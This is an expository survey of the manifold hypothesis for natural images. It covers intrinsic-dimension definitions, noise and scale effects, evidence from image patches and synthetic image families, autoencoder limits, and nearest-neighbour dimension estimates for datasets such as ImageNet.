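# The Low Intrinsic Dimension of Natural Images and the Evidence from Autoencoders and VAEs

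## What it means for images to have a low intrinsic dimension

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one brightness value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The scene it shows may vary in far fewer ways. For example, a cup on a plain table might slide in two directions and turn about its axis, while the lamp above it moves in two directions. If nothing else changes, those five quantities determine the whole photograph.

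The manifold hypothesis extends this observation from one cup to natural images in general, meaning photographs of ordinary scenes. The hypothesis is that these images lie on or near a smooth, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays, and that this surface has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give two reasons to believe it. Filling in pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural image. And anyone can deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image, so natural images form continuous families. Further evidence comes from autoencoders and variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that reduce an image to a short code and rebuild the image from it. But the designer of such a network chooses the code's length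 beforehand, so citing the network's success as evidence may partly assume the hypothesis.

Some autoencoders of the early 1990s were already built on the idea that data can have few underlying dimensions, and two algorithms published in 2000 turned the search for such structure into a research field. Isomap estimates the distances between data points along the surface they lie on, then lays the points out in a few dimensions while preserving those distances. Locally linear embedding records how each point is positioned relative to its nearest neighbours and looks for a low-dimensional layout that keeps those local arrangements. In 2013 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the hypothesis a prominent place in their review of representation learning, the study of how networks form useful codes for data. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer,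 2026) describes the hypothesis's validity as still debated.

### Manifolds, tangent spaces and two kinds of dimension

An image with D pixel values is a point in a space with D axes, one per value. D is called the ambient dimension, and it depends only on the image format. A manifold of dimension d is a set of points that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. Ideally, the cup photographs form a manifold with d = 5 in a space with D = 150,528.

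At each photograph the manifold has a tangent space, the flat d-dimensional plane that touches it there. For the cup, the tangent space has five independent directions, each a pattern of small pixel changes. One corresponds to moving the cup slightly to the left, another to turning it slightly. The remaining 150,523 directions, perpendicular to the tangent space, lead off the manifold to pixel arrays that are no longer photographs of that cup on that table.

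The plane approximates the manifold well only nearby. If the photographer averages two pictures in which the cup's positions are a cup's width apart, the result shows two half-transparent cups instead of one cup midway between them. The family of cup pictures therefore bends away from the straight line between its members. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, point out that principal component analysis, the standard way to fit a flat subspace to data, does not work well on curved sets like this. Mathematicians measure the bending by the reach, the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has exactly one nearest point on it. A sphere's reach is its radius. A manifold that curls tightly or nearly touches itself has a small reach.

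The intrinsic dimension is the number d of coordinates that describe how the data vary. For a collection of images, as opposed to an idealised surface, a definition through probability is more practical. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a randomly drawn image falls within distance r of the image x. The local intrinsic dimension at x, which Schulte and Rügamer call the pointwise dimension, is then

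$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

The share of the data inside a small ball of radius r shrinks like r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Halving the radius leaves half the share on a curve, a quarter on a two-dimensional surface, and one thirty-second on the five-dimensional cup manifold. The intrinsic dimension may differ from image to image, since an image of a blank wall might well be able to change slightly in fewer ways than one of a crowded street.

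### Five claims under one name

People who say that images are low-dimensional can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The strictest version is exact support: every image lies precisely on one manifold of dimension d, with d smaller than D. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues adopt it as a working assumption and consider it useful even if it is slightly off. It is more than slightly off for recorded photographs, because a camera sensor adds a small random error to each pixel separately. Those errors push the image in all D directions, so the noisy images fill a D-dimensional region. The camera then rounds each value to one of 256 levels (8 bits), which leaves an enormous but finite number of possible images. A finite set of points has dimension zero, and a smooth curve can pass through all of them, so exact support with d = 1 would hold for television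 static as well as photographs and is therefore uninformative. Schulte and Rügamer apply the zero-dimension fact to the word fragments that language models read, and argue that it does not transfer to networks' representations of images. The argument here concerns only the stored files. A sensible version of the hypothesis has to describe the light intensities behind the files or allow some deviation from the manifold.

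Closeness to a manifold allows the slack. Fefferman and colleagues make it precise by asking for a manifold M whose mean squared distance from a random image is small:

$$\int d(x, M)^2 \, dP(x) \le \varepsilon,$$

where P is the distribution of the images. They also cap the volume of M and require a minimum reach. Without such limits the claim would again be empty, because a long enough curve could wind its way close to every possible pixel array. Given the limits, they construct a test that uses random samples to decide, up to constant factors, whether a suitable manifold exists. The number of samples depends on the dimension, volume and reach of the manifold and not on D.

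Even if images are close to a manifold on average, some may lie far from it. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, separates the statement that most of the probability lies near a smooth manifold from the statement that every possible image does. The second statement needs an outside assumption that no region of images is too rare to appear in the sample. Finite data cannot establish exact support, meaning that all images lie exactly on the manifold. How much the difference between near and exact matters depends on the use. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves its theorems only for exact support, and assumes that data near a manifold behave the same way once the noise is well above the data's thickness, which is their typical spread around the manifold.

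In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed and tested the claim that image data lie on several disconnected manifolds, whose dimensions may differ, rather than on a single one. No gradual series of natural photographs obviously leads from a teapot to a giraffe, and there is no reason to expect teapots and giraffes to vary in the same number of ways. If they are right, a single estimate of a whole dataset's dimension blends the different dimensions of several manifolds.

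The claim can also mean that images have a low dimension only at a stated scale. From far enough away, any cloud of data looks like a single point, with dimension zero. From closer it may look like a curve, and from closer still the curve may turn out to have width. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper, uses this picture to explain why an estimate of dimension depends on the length scale. Under this reading, a claim such as "the dimension of natural images is 40" is incomplete without the length scale at which it holds.

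Compressibility is the weakest of the five. Images can be compressed a great deal without visible loss, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list this among the intuitive grounds for the hypothesis, but it does not imply a low dimension. If each of the 150,528 values could vary freely and independently within only half of its usual range, the set of possible images would still have full dimension. Yet a compressor could save one bit on every value, and an array filled at random from the full range would fall in the set with probability 2 to the power −150,528. The rarity of natural images among random arrays therefore does not imply a low dimension either.

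Compression is related to dimension through how the number of bits changes with precision. Papamakarios (2019), in *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference*, explains that to locate an image to within a small neighbourhood, an ideal compressor uses a number of bits equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of that neighbourhood's probability. By the definition of local dimension above, each halving of the neighbourhood's radius then adds about d(x) bits, which is five on the cup manifold and 150,528 in the half-range example. The dimension is this rate of increase, while the size of a file at one fixed precision gives only the total number of bits.

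### How noise changes the dimension with scale

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, uses a simple example to show how noise affects estimates of intrinsic dimension. He drew 20,000 points along a spiral in the plane, a one-dimensional curve, and shifted each coordinate by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.001. He then applied a nearest-neighbour estimator, which infers dimension from the distances between each point and its closest neighbours. When the neighbours were closer than σ, the estimate was two, because at that distance the noise spreads the points across both dimensions of the plane. When they were more than about 10σ away, the estimate was one. Between those distances it fell gradually from two to one, and it was still closer to two than to one when the average neighbour was 4σ away.

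Noise can shift a photograph in D independent directions, one for each value in the image. Two exposures of an unchanged scene, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each value, lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ apart, since the squared errors of all the values add up. For a 224 by 224 colour image and noise of one grey level out of 255, this distance is about 549 grey levels, and structure at smaller distances is hard to detect. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 50 grey levels lie about 19,400 apart, so a low dimension, if there is one, could be detected at distances between these two.

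Real sensor noise raises the estimated dimension, as predicted. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) filmed scale models of a city, a forest and other landscapes, repeating the same precisely controlled motion under a daylight reference and five standard levels of night light. The frames match pixel for pixel, so only the light differs. In daylight, two nearest-neighbour estimators gave dimensions of about 2.2 and 3.1. The estimates stayed there under a full moon, rose to about 7 and then 20 as the light fell, and reached 31 to 36 at the level of an overcast, moonless night. At that level, the correlation between a frame and its daylight counterpart had dropped to 0.23.

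The absolute numbers deserve little weight. Successive video frames resemble each other closely, which keeps the daylight figure low, and independent pixel noise has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, rather than the thirty-odd estimated. The estimators are known to fall short when the true dimension is high, so Rueff and colleagues rely only on the change from level to level. That change is hard to explain except by noise, so two datasets with the same subjects can yield quite different dimensions because one camera was worse.

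### What a low dimension would buy

Intrinsic dimension matters because learning in many dimensions can require enormous amounts of data, and a 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 pixel values, each a dimension. Papamakarios gives an example with only eight dimensions, in which points are scattered evenly in a cube with sides of length one. One should expect to draw more than a thousand trillion points to find even one within 0.01 of a chosen location.

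Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, worked out how this changes when the data lie near a manifold. They measured error by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either the true or the estimated manifold lies from the other one. The minimax error is the error of the best possible method on the hardest case in the class. With n samples it falls, up to a logarithmic factor, as

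$$n^{-2/(2+d)},$$

with d in the exponent and D nowhere. To halve the error, one must multiply the number of samples by 2 to the power (2 + d)/2. At d = 10 this is 2 to the power 6, or 64 times the data. At d = 40 it is 2 to the power 21, about two million times. If d were close to the 150,528 of the ambient space, the multiplier would have more than 22,000 digits. So "lower than D" is not enough to make learning feasible, and the difference between 10 and 40 matters a lot.

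This result assumes a convenient kind of noise, which moves each point only perpendicular to the manifold and by less than the reach. Genovese and colleagues call that assumption critical, and a follow-up paper supports this. In *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss*, Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2011) found a slightly better rate, n to the power −2/d, without noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise of fixed size in every direction, they proved that the error cannot fall faster than a constant divided by log n. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of samples, for example from a million to a trillion, whatever d is.

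The estimator that attains the 2010 rate is a theoretical device rather than a usable method, and the simple estimator in the same paper has an error bound that again depends on D. The formulas also hide constants that depend on quantities such as reach and volume, which Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, stress are usually unobservable for real data. The rate is best read as describing how much a low dimension could help, and it remains open how much it does help a given network on photographs.

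### The models, and a limit on what they can do to dimension

Four types of network supply most of the evidence from models.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which turns an image x into a code of κ numbers, and a decoder g, which turns the code back into an image. The designer chooses κ, called the latent dimension, and training adjusts f and g to minimise the average squared error between x and g(f(x)). If images lay exactly on a manifold of dimension d, perfect reconstruction might still need a code of more than d numbers, though Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that 2d + 1 would always be enough. For example, the surface of a sphere is two-dimensional, but no continuous code of two numbers gives every point a different code.

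In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder describes a range of plausible codes for each image by giving a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate. Training draws a code from that range, decodes it, and penalises both the pixel error, measured relative to an assumed noise variance γ around the reconstruction, and any departure of the codes from a standard Gaussian distribution. Storing information in a coordinate increases the second penalty. The coordinates that a trained VAE still uses to store information are its active dimensions. Decoding a random Gaussian code produces a new image.

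A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random codes into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real photographs. The two networks train against each other, and there is no encoder. GANs and VAEs are both pushforward models, which make images by passing simple random noise through a network.

A diffusion model uses a network, the denoiser, trained to estimate a real image from a copy with added Gaussian noise of variance t, for many values of t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The denoiser's output also gives the score, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy images, which points towards more probable images. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels does not compress images into a short code.

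A map f is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Schulte and Rügamer note that the usual parts of a network (linear and convolutional layers, common activation functions, pooling, normalisation) are each Lipschitz, and conclude that most whole networks are too. They then prove that such a map cannot raise the local dimension. For example, a Lipschitz network can bend and fold a line but cannot make it fill a square. Every point within r of an input lands within Lr of the output, so the ball of radius Lr around the output holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around the input. The probability around the output therefore cannot shrink faster than the probability around the input as r goes to zero.

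So a decoder that receives codes of 64 numbers produces images with at most 64 dimensions, apart from any pixel noise added afterwards. This would be true even if it were trained on television static. The low dimension of a VAE's or GAN's output follows from the chosen code size, and only the match between that output and real photographs can count as evidence about photographs. The dimension of an encoder's codes doesn't establish the dimension of the images either, since the codes may have fewer dimensions than the images they came from. A diffusion model on pixels starts from noise that already has all D dimensions, so the Lipschitz fact doesn't limit its images to fewer than D.

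## Evidence from small image patches and from image families with known factors

A trained network can give its output a low dimension whatever the data, so evidence that doesn't involve a network is valuable. Such evidence is hard to get from full photographs because each has 150,528 values, and no collection of images comes close to filling a space with that many dimensions. Researchers have made the problem smaller in two ways. Some cut photographs into patches of a few pixels, which have so few dimensions that one can map where the patches lie. Others create their own images by varying a few chosen factors, such as the angle of a turntable, so they know the intrinsic dimension beforehand.

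### Edges in patches of nine pixels

*The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images* (Lee, Pedersen and Mumford, 2003) sampled 5,000 random patches of 3 × 3 pixels from each of 4,167 black-and-white photographs. It kept the 1,000 patches with the highest contrast from each photograph, about 4.2 million in all.

They took the logarithm of each of the nine values, because the light on a scene varies widely while its surfaces stay the same. Subtracting the patch's mean removed its overall brightness and left eight dimensions. They then divided by the contrast,

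$$\|x\|_D = \sqrt{\sum_{i \sim j} (x_i - x_j)^2},$$

where the sum runs over the 12 pairs of pixels that share a side. Every patch now has a contrast of one, which leaves seven dimensions. After a change of coordinates, each patch is a point on a seven-dimensional sphere, the surface of a ball in eight-dimensional space. The distance between two patches is an angle.

Lee and colleagues divided this sphere into 17,520 cells and found half of the patches in cells that make up less than 6% of its volume. Patches with no structure beyond the resemblance of neighbouring pixels would cover the sphere roughly evenly. The patches in the fullest cells looked like blurred edges. At this coarse resolution, however, the patches are far from confined to a thin surface, since a code designed for an even spread would waste only 1.62 of the roughly 14 bits it uses to identify each patch's cell.

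They computed how a camera records an ideal edge, a straight line between a light region and a dark one, when each pixel averages the light that falls on it. Two numbers describe the edge, its orientation and its distance from the centre of the patch, so the ideal edges form a two-dimensional surface inside the seven-dimensional sphere. About half of the patches lie within 26 degrees of that surface, in a neighbourhood that takes up 9% of the sphere's volume.

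An angle of 26 degrees is not especially close, since every point on the sphere is within about 60 degrees of the surface. How density changes with distance is better evidence. When the angle θ to the surface is below about 10 degrees, the density of patches grows like θ^−2.5 as θ shrinks, and Lee and colleagues infer that it is infinite on the surface.

In the same data, the number of patches within an angle θ of the surface falls roughly like θ to the power 2.4 as θ shrinks, so almost none lie exactly on the surface, even though the density there is infinite. A small ball of radius r centred on an ideal edge extends along the surface in two directions, which contributes a factor of r², and away from the surface, which contributes a factor of r to the power 2.4. The fraction of patches inside the ball therefore shrinks like r to the power 4.4. By the definition of dimension through probability,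 high-contrast patches near an ideal edge have a dimension of about 4.4 at distances of a few degrees, which is more than two but less than seven.

### A Klein bottle among the densest patches

In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008) used the same kind of patches to study the shape of the densest regions. They used persistent homology, which links data points that lie within a certain distance of each other and counts the separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids as that distance gradually increases. Features that last over a long range of distances probably reflect the data's underlying shape, while brief ones are likely to be accidents of sampling.

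*Topology and Data* (Carlsson, 2009) retraces the analysis. It estimates density from the distance between a patch and its k-th nearest neighbour, with a shorter distance meaning higher density. With k = 300, which averages over wide neighbourhoods, the densest 30% of a sample of 50,000 patches contained one lasting loop. Each patch on this loop brightens steadily in one direction, and that direction rotates through a full circle around the loop. With k = 15, a finer measure, five loops appeared. Three circles explain them. One is the original circle, and the other two each cross it at two points. Along each of the extra circles, an edge gradually turns into a bar. The edges and bars are all vertical on one of these circles and all horizontal on the other.

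All three circles fit on a single two-dimensional surface. Its patches have the form

$$f(x, y) = q(\lambda x + \mu y), \qquad \lambda^2 + \mu^2 = 1,$$

where q is a quadratic function of one variable, and f has mean zero and a fixed overall size. One coordinate is the direction (λ, μ) in which the brightness changes. The other is the mixture of linear and quadratic terms in q, which determines whether the patch looks more like an edge or a bar. Each coordinate runs around a circle. Reversing the direction and also the sign of the linear term gives the same patch again, and joining these duplicates turns the surface into a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside that cannot fit into three-dimensional space without passing through itself.

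A sample of 10,000 patches from the densest 10% showed the three circles clearly but no Klein bottle, and enlarging the sample did not help. Based on the model, the researchers expected bars at an angle to the pixel grid to be the rarest patches on the surface. They picked 30 such bars at random from the model, found the real patches closest to each and added them to the sample. The sample then had one piece, two loops and one void, which matches a Klein bottle, and a further calculation ruled out a torus, the surface of a ring. This confirms that real patches are consistent with a surface proposed in advance, which is weaker evidence than finding the surface without using the model. Carlsson describes a concentration around a Klein bottle that thins out strongly at the slanted bars. He attributes the preference for vertical and horizontal patterns partly to nature and partly to the camera's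 square pixels.

Liang, in *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches*, reports subsets with the same shapes, a circle and a Klein bottle, among larger patches of 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 pixels, where the ambient dimension is 64 or 81 instead of nine. This fits what Lee and colleagues expected, which was that the dimension of such a surface depends on the pattern and not on the number of pixels. They expected two dimensions for edges and three for bars that can also vary in width. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) describes similar structure in the filters of trained image-recognition networks, but this is hardly independent evidence, since a filter responds most strongly to patches that resemble it.

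### How much of a photograph these patches cover

According to *Move Schedules* (2021), a paper on faster methods for persistent homology, about 60% of the high-contrast patches lie close to the Klein bottle, in about 21% of the sphere's volume. Patches are therefore about three times as dense there as they would be if spread evenly over the sphere. But only a fifth of the sampled patches are high-contrast, so those near the Klein bottle make up about 12% of the whole sample. The densest tenth of the high-contrast patches, in which the three circles stand out, makes up 2% of the sample.

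The other four fifths show things like clear sky, plain walls and deep shadow. *From Loops to Klein Bottles*, an introduction to the subject, explains that these nearly constant patches would dominate the statistics if they were kept, and hide the structure of the rest. Lee and colleagues also argue that high-contrast regions contain most of a scene's content, and they report that their results hardly depend on the exact cut-off. They suspect that low-contrast patches follow a different distribution, perhaps a Gaussian one. If so, the omitted patches could well have the full nine dimensions at a fine scale, even though brightness alone describes them well at a coarse scale.

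Normalisation removes each patch's brightness and contrast. Restoring these two dimensions turns the two-dimensional Klein bottle into a four-dimensional set in the nine-dimensional space of patches.

Chandler and Field (2007), in *Estimates of the Information Content and Dimensionality of Natural Scenes from Proximity Distributions*, studied patches of up to 8 × 8 pixels without assuming that they lie on a particular surface. They measured how quickly the distance from a patch to its nearest neighbour among n others shrinks as n grows. For data of dimension d, this distance shrinks roughly like n to the power −1/d, so doubling n brings the nearest neighbour about 7% closer if d is 10, but only about 1% closer if d is 64.

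The same distances can be used to estimate entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a patch at a given precision. Chandler and Field found that 8 × 8 patches of white noise have more than twice the entropy of natural ones. Patches of noise whose power spectrum matches that of natural scenes, meaning that coarse and fine detail are equally balanced in both, have over two thirds more entropy than natural ones. The second comparison is more informative because it shows structure beyond the correlation between pairs of pixels. Both figures are extrapolated, because even a million samples are sparse in 64 dimensions. A low entropy also shows only that the patches compress well. The estimated dimension changed with the number of samples. At low sampling densities, natural patches had a significantly lower dimension than either kind of noise, but neighbours are far apart at those densities,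 so this result applies to a coarse scale.

### Families of images with known factors

When researchers generate the images themselves, they know how many factors vary and can check an estimate of dimension against that number. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced Isomap in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* and tested it on 698 rendered images of one face, each 64 × 64 pixels. They varied only the head's left-right angle, its up-down angle and the direction of the light. Using only the 4,096 pixel values of each image, Isomap arranged the images in three dimensions, whose axes had correlations of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 with the three factors. The faces have since become a standard test for estimators of dimension.

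Isomap relies on the strong assumption that distances along the surface match ordinary distances in a flat region without holes or dents. Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image Manifolds which are Isometric to Euclidean Space*, worked out when this holds for simple pictures. It holds for a symmetric object that slides around and for a cartoon face that changes expression, provided one first rescales the distances. It can fail when several discs move independently but cannot touch, because the forbidden positions leave holes in the region.

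The rescaling is necessary because sharp edges make these surfaces rough. Suppose a black disc of radius R on a white background moves a small distance h. The two pictures differ only in two thin crescents, whose total area is about 4Rh. If black and white differ by one unit, the distance between the pictures is the square root of that area,

$$2\sqrt{Rh}.$$

On a smooth surface, the distance would be proportional to the shift h. With sharp edges, a shift a hundred times smaller reduces the distance only tenfold, so the family has no tangent direction at any point. Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, showed that this is generally true of images with sharp edges. When they fitted a plane to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, it kept rotating into new dimensions.

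This roughness raises the dimension of the family. If the disc moves along a line, the pictures within a distance r of a given one come from shifts of up to r²/4R, so their share of the data shrinks in proportion to r². Under the definition through probability, this family therefore has dimension two although it has only one factor, and in general sharp edges make the dimension twice the number of factors. Real pixels remove the effect at the finest scale because they average the light that falls on them, so a shift of less than a pixel changes the border pixels in proportion to the shift. This averaging also makes the edge surface of Lee and colleagues smooth. An estimator applied to sharp images whose neighbours differ by shifts of several pixels may still give a dimension higher than the number of factors.

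### Dense grids of shapes and turntable photographs

Koulakis and Seibold built image families dense enough to measure such geometry directly. They regenerated dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, as 64 × 64 images of a square, an ellipse and a heart. Each shape takes 16 values each of size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, which gives 196,608 images and a known dimension of four. They also extended COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, by digitally rotating and resizing the pictures, which gave 92,160 images with three factors.

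Photographs of an object on a turntable trace a loop in pixel space as the rotation angle changes, because a full turn brings back the first view. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles* (2018) applied persistent homology to 360 original COIL-20 photographs of 448 × 416 pixels and constructed a circular coordinate from each of the six most persistent loops.

With the dense grids, Koulakis and Seibold tested how quickly the error of a fitted manifold falls as the number n of training images grows. For each test image, their geometric method fitted a flat plane of the known dimension d to the nearest training images and measured the test image's distance from that plane. They took the largest distance as the error and fitted a power law, n to the power −A, to it. They then compared A with two theoretical exponents, the minimax exponent 2/(2 + d) of Genovese and colleagues and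 the exponent 1/d, which follows from a fitting algorithm by Fefferman, Ivanov and colleagues (2018).

| Data and method | d | Measured A | 2/(2 + d) | 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, local planes | 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Torus, local planes | 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| dSprites, local planes | 1 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| dSprites, local planes | 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| dSprites, local planes | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
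| dSprites, local planes | 4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| COIL-20, local planes | 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| dSprites, β-VAE | 4 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

On the smooth sphere and torus, the error fell faster than either exponent predicts, which is possible because the minimax rate describes the hardest manifold in a class. On every image family, the error fell more slowly than either exponent predicts. With four factors, halving the error took about 23 times as many images, compared with 8 times under the minimax rate. Koulakis and Seibold conclude that 1/d fits the results better, which is true for three and four factors but not for one. They also chose the constants in the theoretical formulas to fit the measured curves, so the experiment tests only the exponents.

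Sharp edges may explain part of the gap. If neighbouring training images are n^(−1/d) apart in their factors, the error should fall with an exponent of 1/(2d) under the square-root rule. This gives exponents of 0.50 and 0.25 for one and two factors, close to the measured 0.48 and 0.27, and 0.17 for COIL-20, matching the measured value. For dSprites with three and four factors, it gives 0.17 and 0.13, well below the measured values, so some of the agreement could be luck.

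The β-VAE in the last row is a VAE that gives extra weight to the penalty on its codes. It had 10 latent coordinates for four factors and ran with standard settings. At its exponent of 0.11, halving the error would take more than 500 times as much data, although a single power law fitted its results poorly. The network may have benefited from the low dimension of the data, but its worst-case error fell more slowly than that of simple planes as data was added.

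Koulakis and Seibold followed the images through successive layers of the β-VAEs and found that curvature rose and reach fell in the deeper ones, so the surfaces bent more tightly and came closer to touching themselves. The encoders therefore did not simply flatten the data surface, since that would have reduced the curvature. The average distance between the surfaces of different objects also grew towards the latent code. The direction of these trends is more reliable than the measured values because curvature is very sensitive to the pixel grid. When the steps between images become very small while the images stay at 64 × 64 pixels, neighbouring images differ mainly in how the shape happens to fall on the pixels.

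### Other natural signals

Patches from other sensors also cluster, but in different shapes. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis on range images, in which a laser scanner records the distance to the nearest surface. About 80% of the high-contrast patches lay in 0.14% of the sphere's volume, within 30 degrees of one of the 510 patterns that contain only two distances. The patches form separate clusters rather than a surface, probably because a scanner usually records the nearest object within a pixel, whereas a camera blends several. The geometry therefore depends partly on the sensor. *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026) notes that range patches of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels do form circles, as camera patches do. It also describes a torus among patches of optical flow, the pattern of motion between video frames, with one circle of flow patterns for each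 direction in which the camera can move. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) uses sound to show a limit on any such result. Two one-second stretches of a recording a minute apart may share a speaker, but if the minute between them is known, neither adds much information about the other. So even if short stretches of speech had a low dimension, that would not keep the dimension of a long recording low.

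### Why parts give only a lower limit

The set of patches and any staged family can have a much lower dimension than the set of all images, but not a higher one. Two crops are never further apart than the images they come from, so by the Lipschitz fact cropping cannot raise the dimension. A staged family is a subset of the images it is drawn from, so the 698 faces show that the set of all face images has at least three dimensions. They set no upper limit, because the experimenters chose the three factors. A street scene has many more factors, too many to sample on a dense grid. At 16 values per factor, ten factors would require about a trillion images of a single object.

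The more strongly distant regions of a photograph constrain each other, the less the dimension of whole photographs exceeds that of their patches. Vandermeulen and colleagues plotted the grey values of pairs of pixels across 100 small photographs. Adjacent pixels fell close to a diagonal line, while distant pixels scattered widely. They argue that the manifold hypothesis suits local structure, and that near-independence between distant regions is a separate, complementary property. However, each plot shows only two pixels, so wide scatter rules out only a dimension below two. Images on a 40-dimensional manifold could produce the same plots.

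A 224 × 224 greyscale photograph contains 5,476 separate patches of 3 × 3 pixels. If every patch varied independently in four dimensions, two for the Klein bottle and one each for brightness and contrast, the photographs would have 21,904 dimensions. But the same kinds of patches could occur in a family of photographs with only five dimensions if a few factors governed the whole scene, as in the cup photographs. Edges continue from one patch into the next, so the real figure must be lower than 21,904, but we can't tell how much lower from the statistics of isolated patches.

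## Estimates from distances between neighbouring images

Patches and staged families set only a lower limit on the dimension of whole photographs, so an actual estimate has to come from the photographs themselves. The usual method estimates dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours in a large collection. It doesn't need a trained network or a list of the factors behind the images. For example, it has given estimates of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

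### From neighbour counts to a dimension

If the images near a given image x lie on a flat d-dimensional surface with constant density, the number of images within a distance r of x grows in proportion to r to the power d. In 2004 Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this rule into a maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which picks the d that makes the observed distances most probable.

Let $T_j$ be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The k − 1 neighbours closer than $T_k$ lie scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius $T_k$. A smaller ball with a fraction u of that radius has a fraction $u^d$ of the volume, so each neighbour falls inside it with probability $u^d$, and the probability density of u is $d\,u^{d-1}$. Writing $u_j = T_j/T_k$, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is, up to a constant,

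$$(k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log u_j.$$

It is highest where its derivative with respect to d is zero, which gives

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \dots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}.$$

For example, if an image's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the logarithms of the ratios of the largest distance to the other three are 0.223, 0.105 and 0.051. They add up to about 0.38, so the estimate is 3/0.38, or about 7.9. Only the ratios of the distances matter, so the unit of measurement has no effect. The estimate is higher when the distances are more alike, because in many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

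A single image with a handful of neighbours gives a very rough figure, so Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all images. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out in 2005 that one should average the reciprocals instead and invert the result:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat d(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

If the assumptions hold, each logarithm in the formula averages 1/d, so the reciprocals of the local estimates are correct on average. The local estimates are too high on average, by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is two when k is 3. For two images with local estimates of 5 and 20, the plain average is 12.5, and the corrected one, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, is 8.

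Small choices like this noticeably change the results. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give a version with k in place of k − 1, which yields 10.5 for the four distances above.

TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each image. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first is $m^{-d}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away for a quarter of the points on a two-dimensional surface, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN computes the ratio of the two distances for every image and finds the d that best fits the distribution of these ratios. Schulte and Rügamer show that it is the MLE with k = 2. Using only two neighbours keeps the neighbourhood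 as small as possible, which limits the effect of curvature and uneven density but makes the estimate sensitive to noise.

### Seven datasets and a check with generated images

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied the MLE with averaged reciprocals to seven standard datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers, and CelebA of celebrity faces. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 and 100 categories, while MS-COCO and ImageNet contain larger photographs of everyday scenes and objects. For the largest datasets, Pope, Zhu and colleagues calculated local estimates only for a random sample of images but searched the whole dataset for those images' neighbours.

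| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

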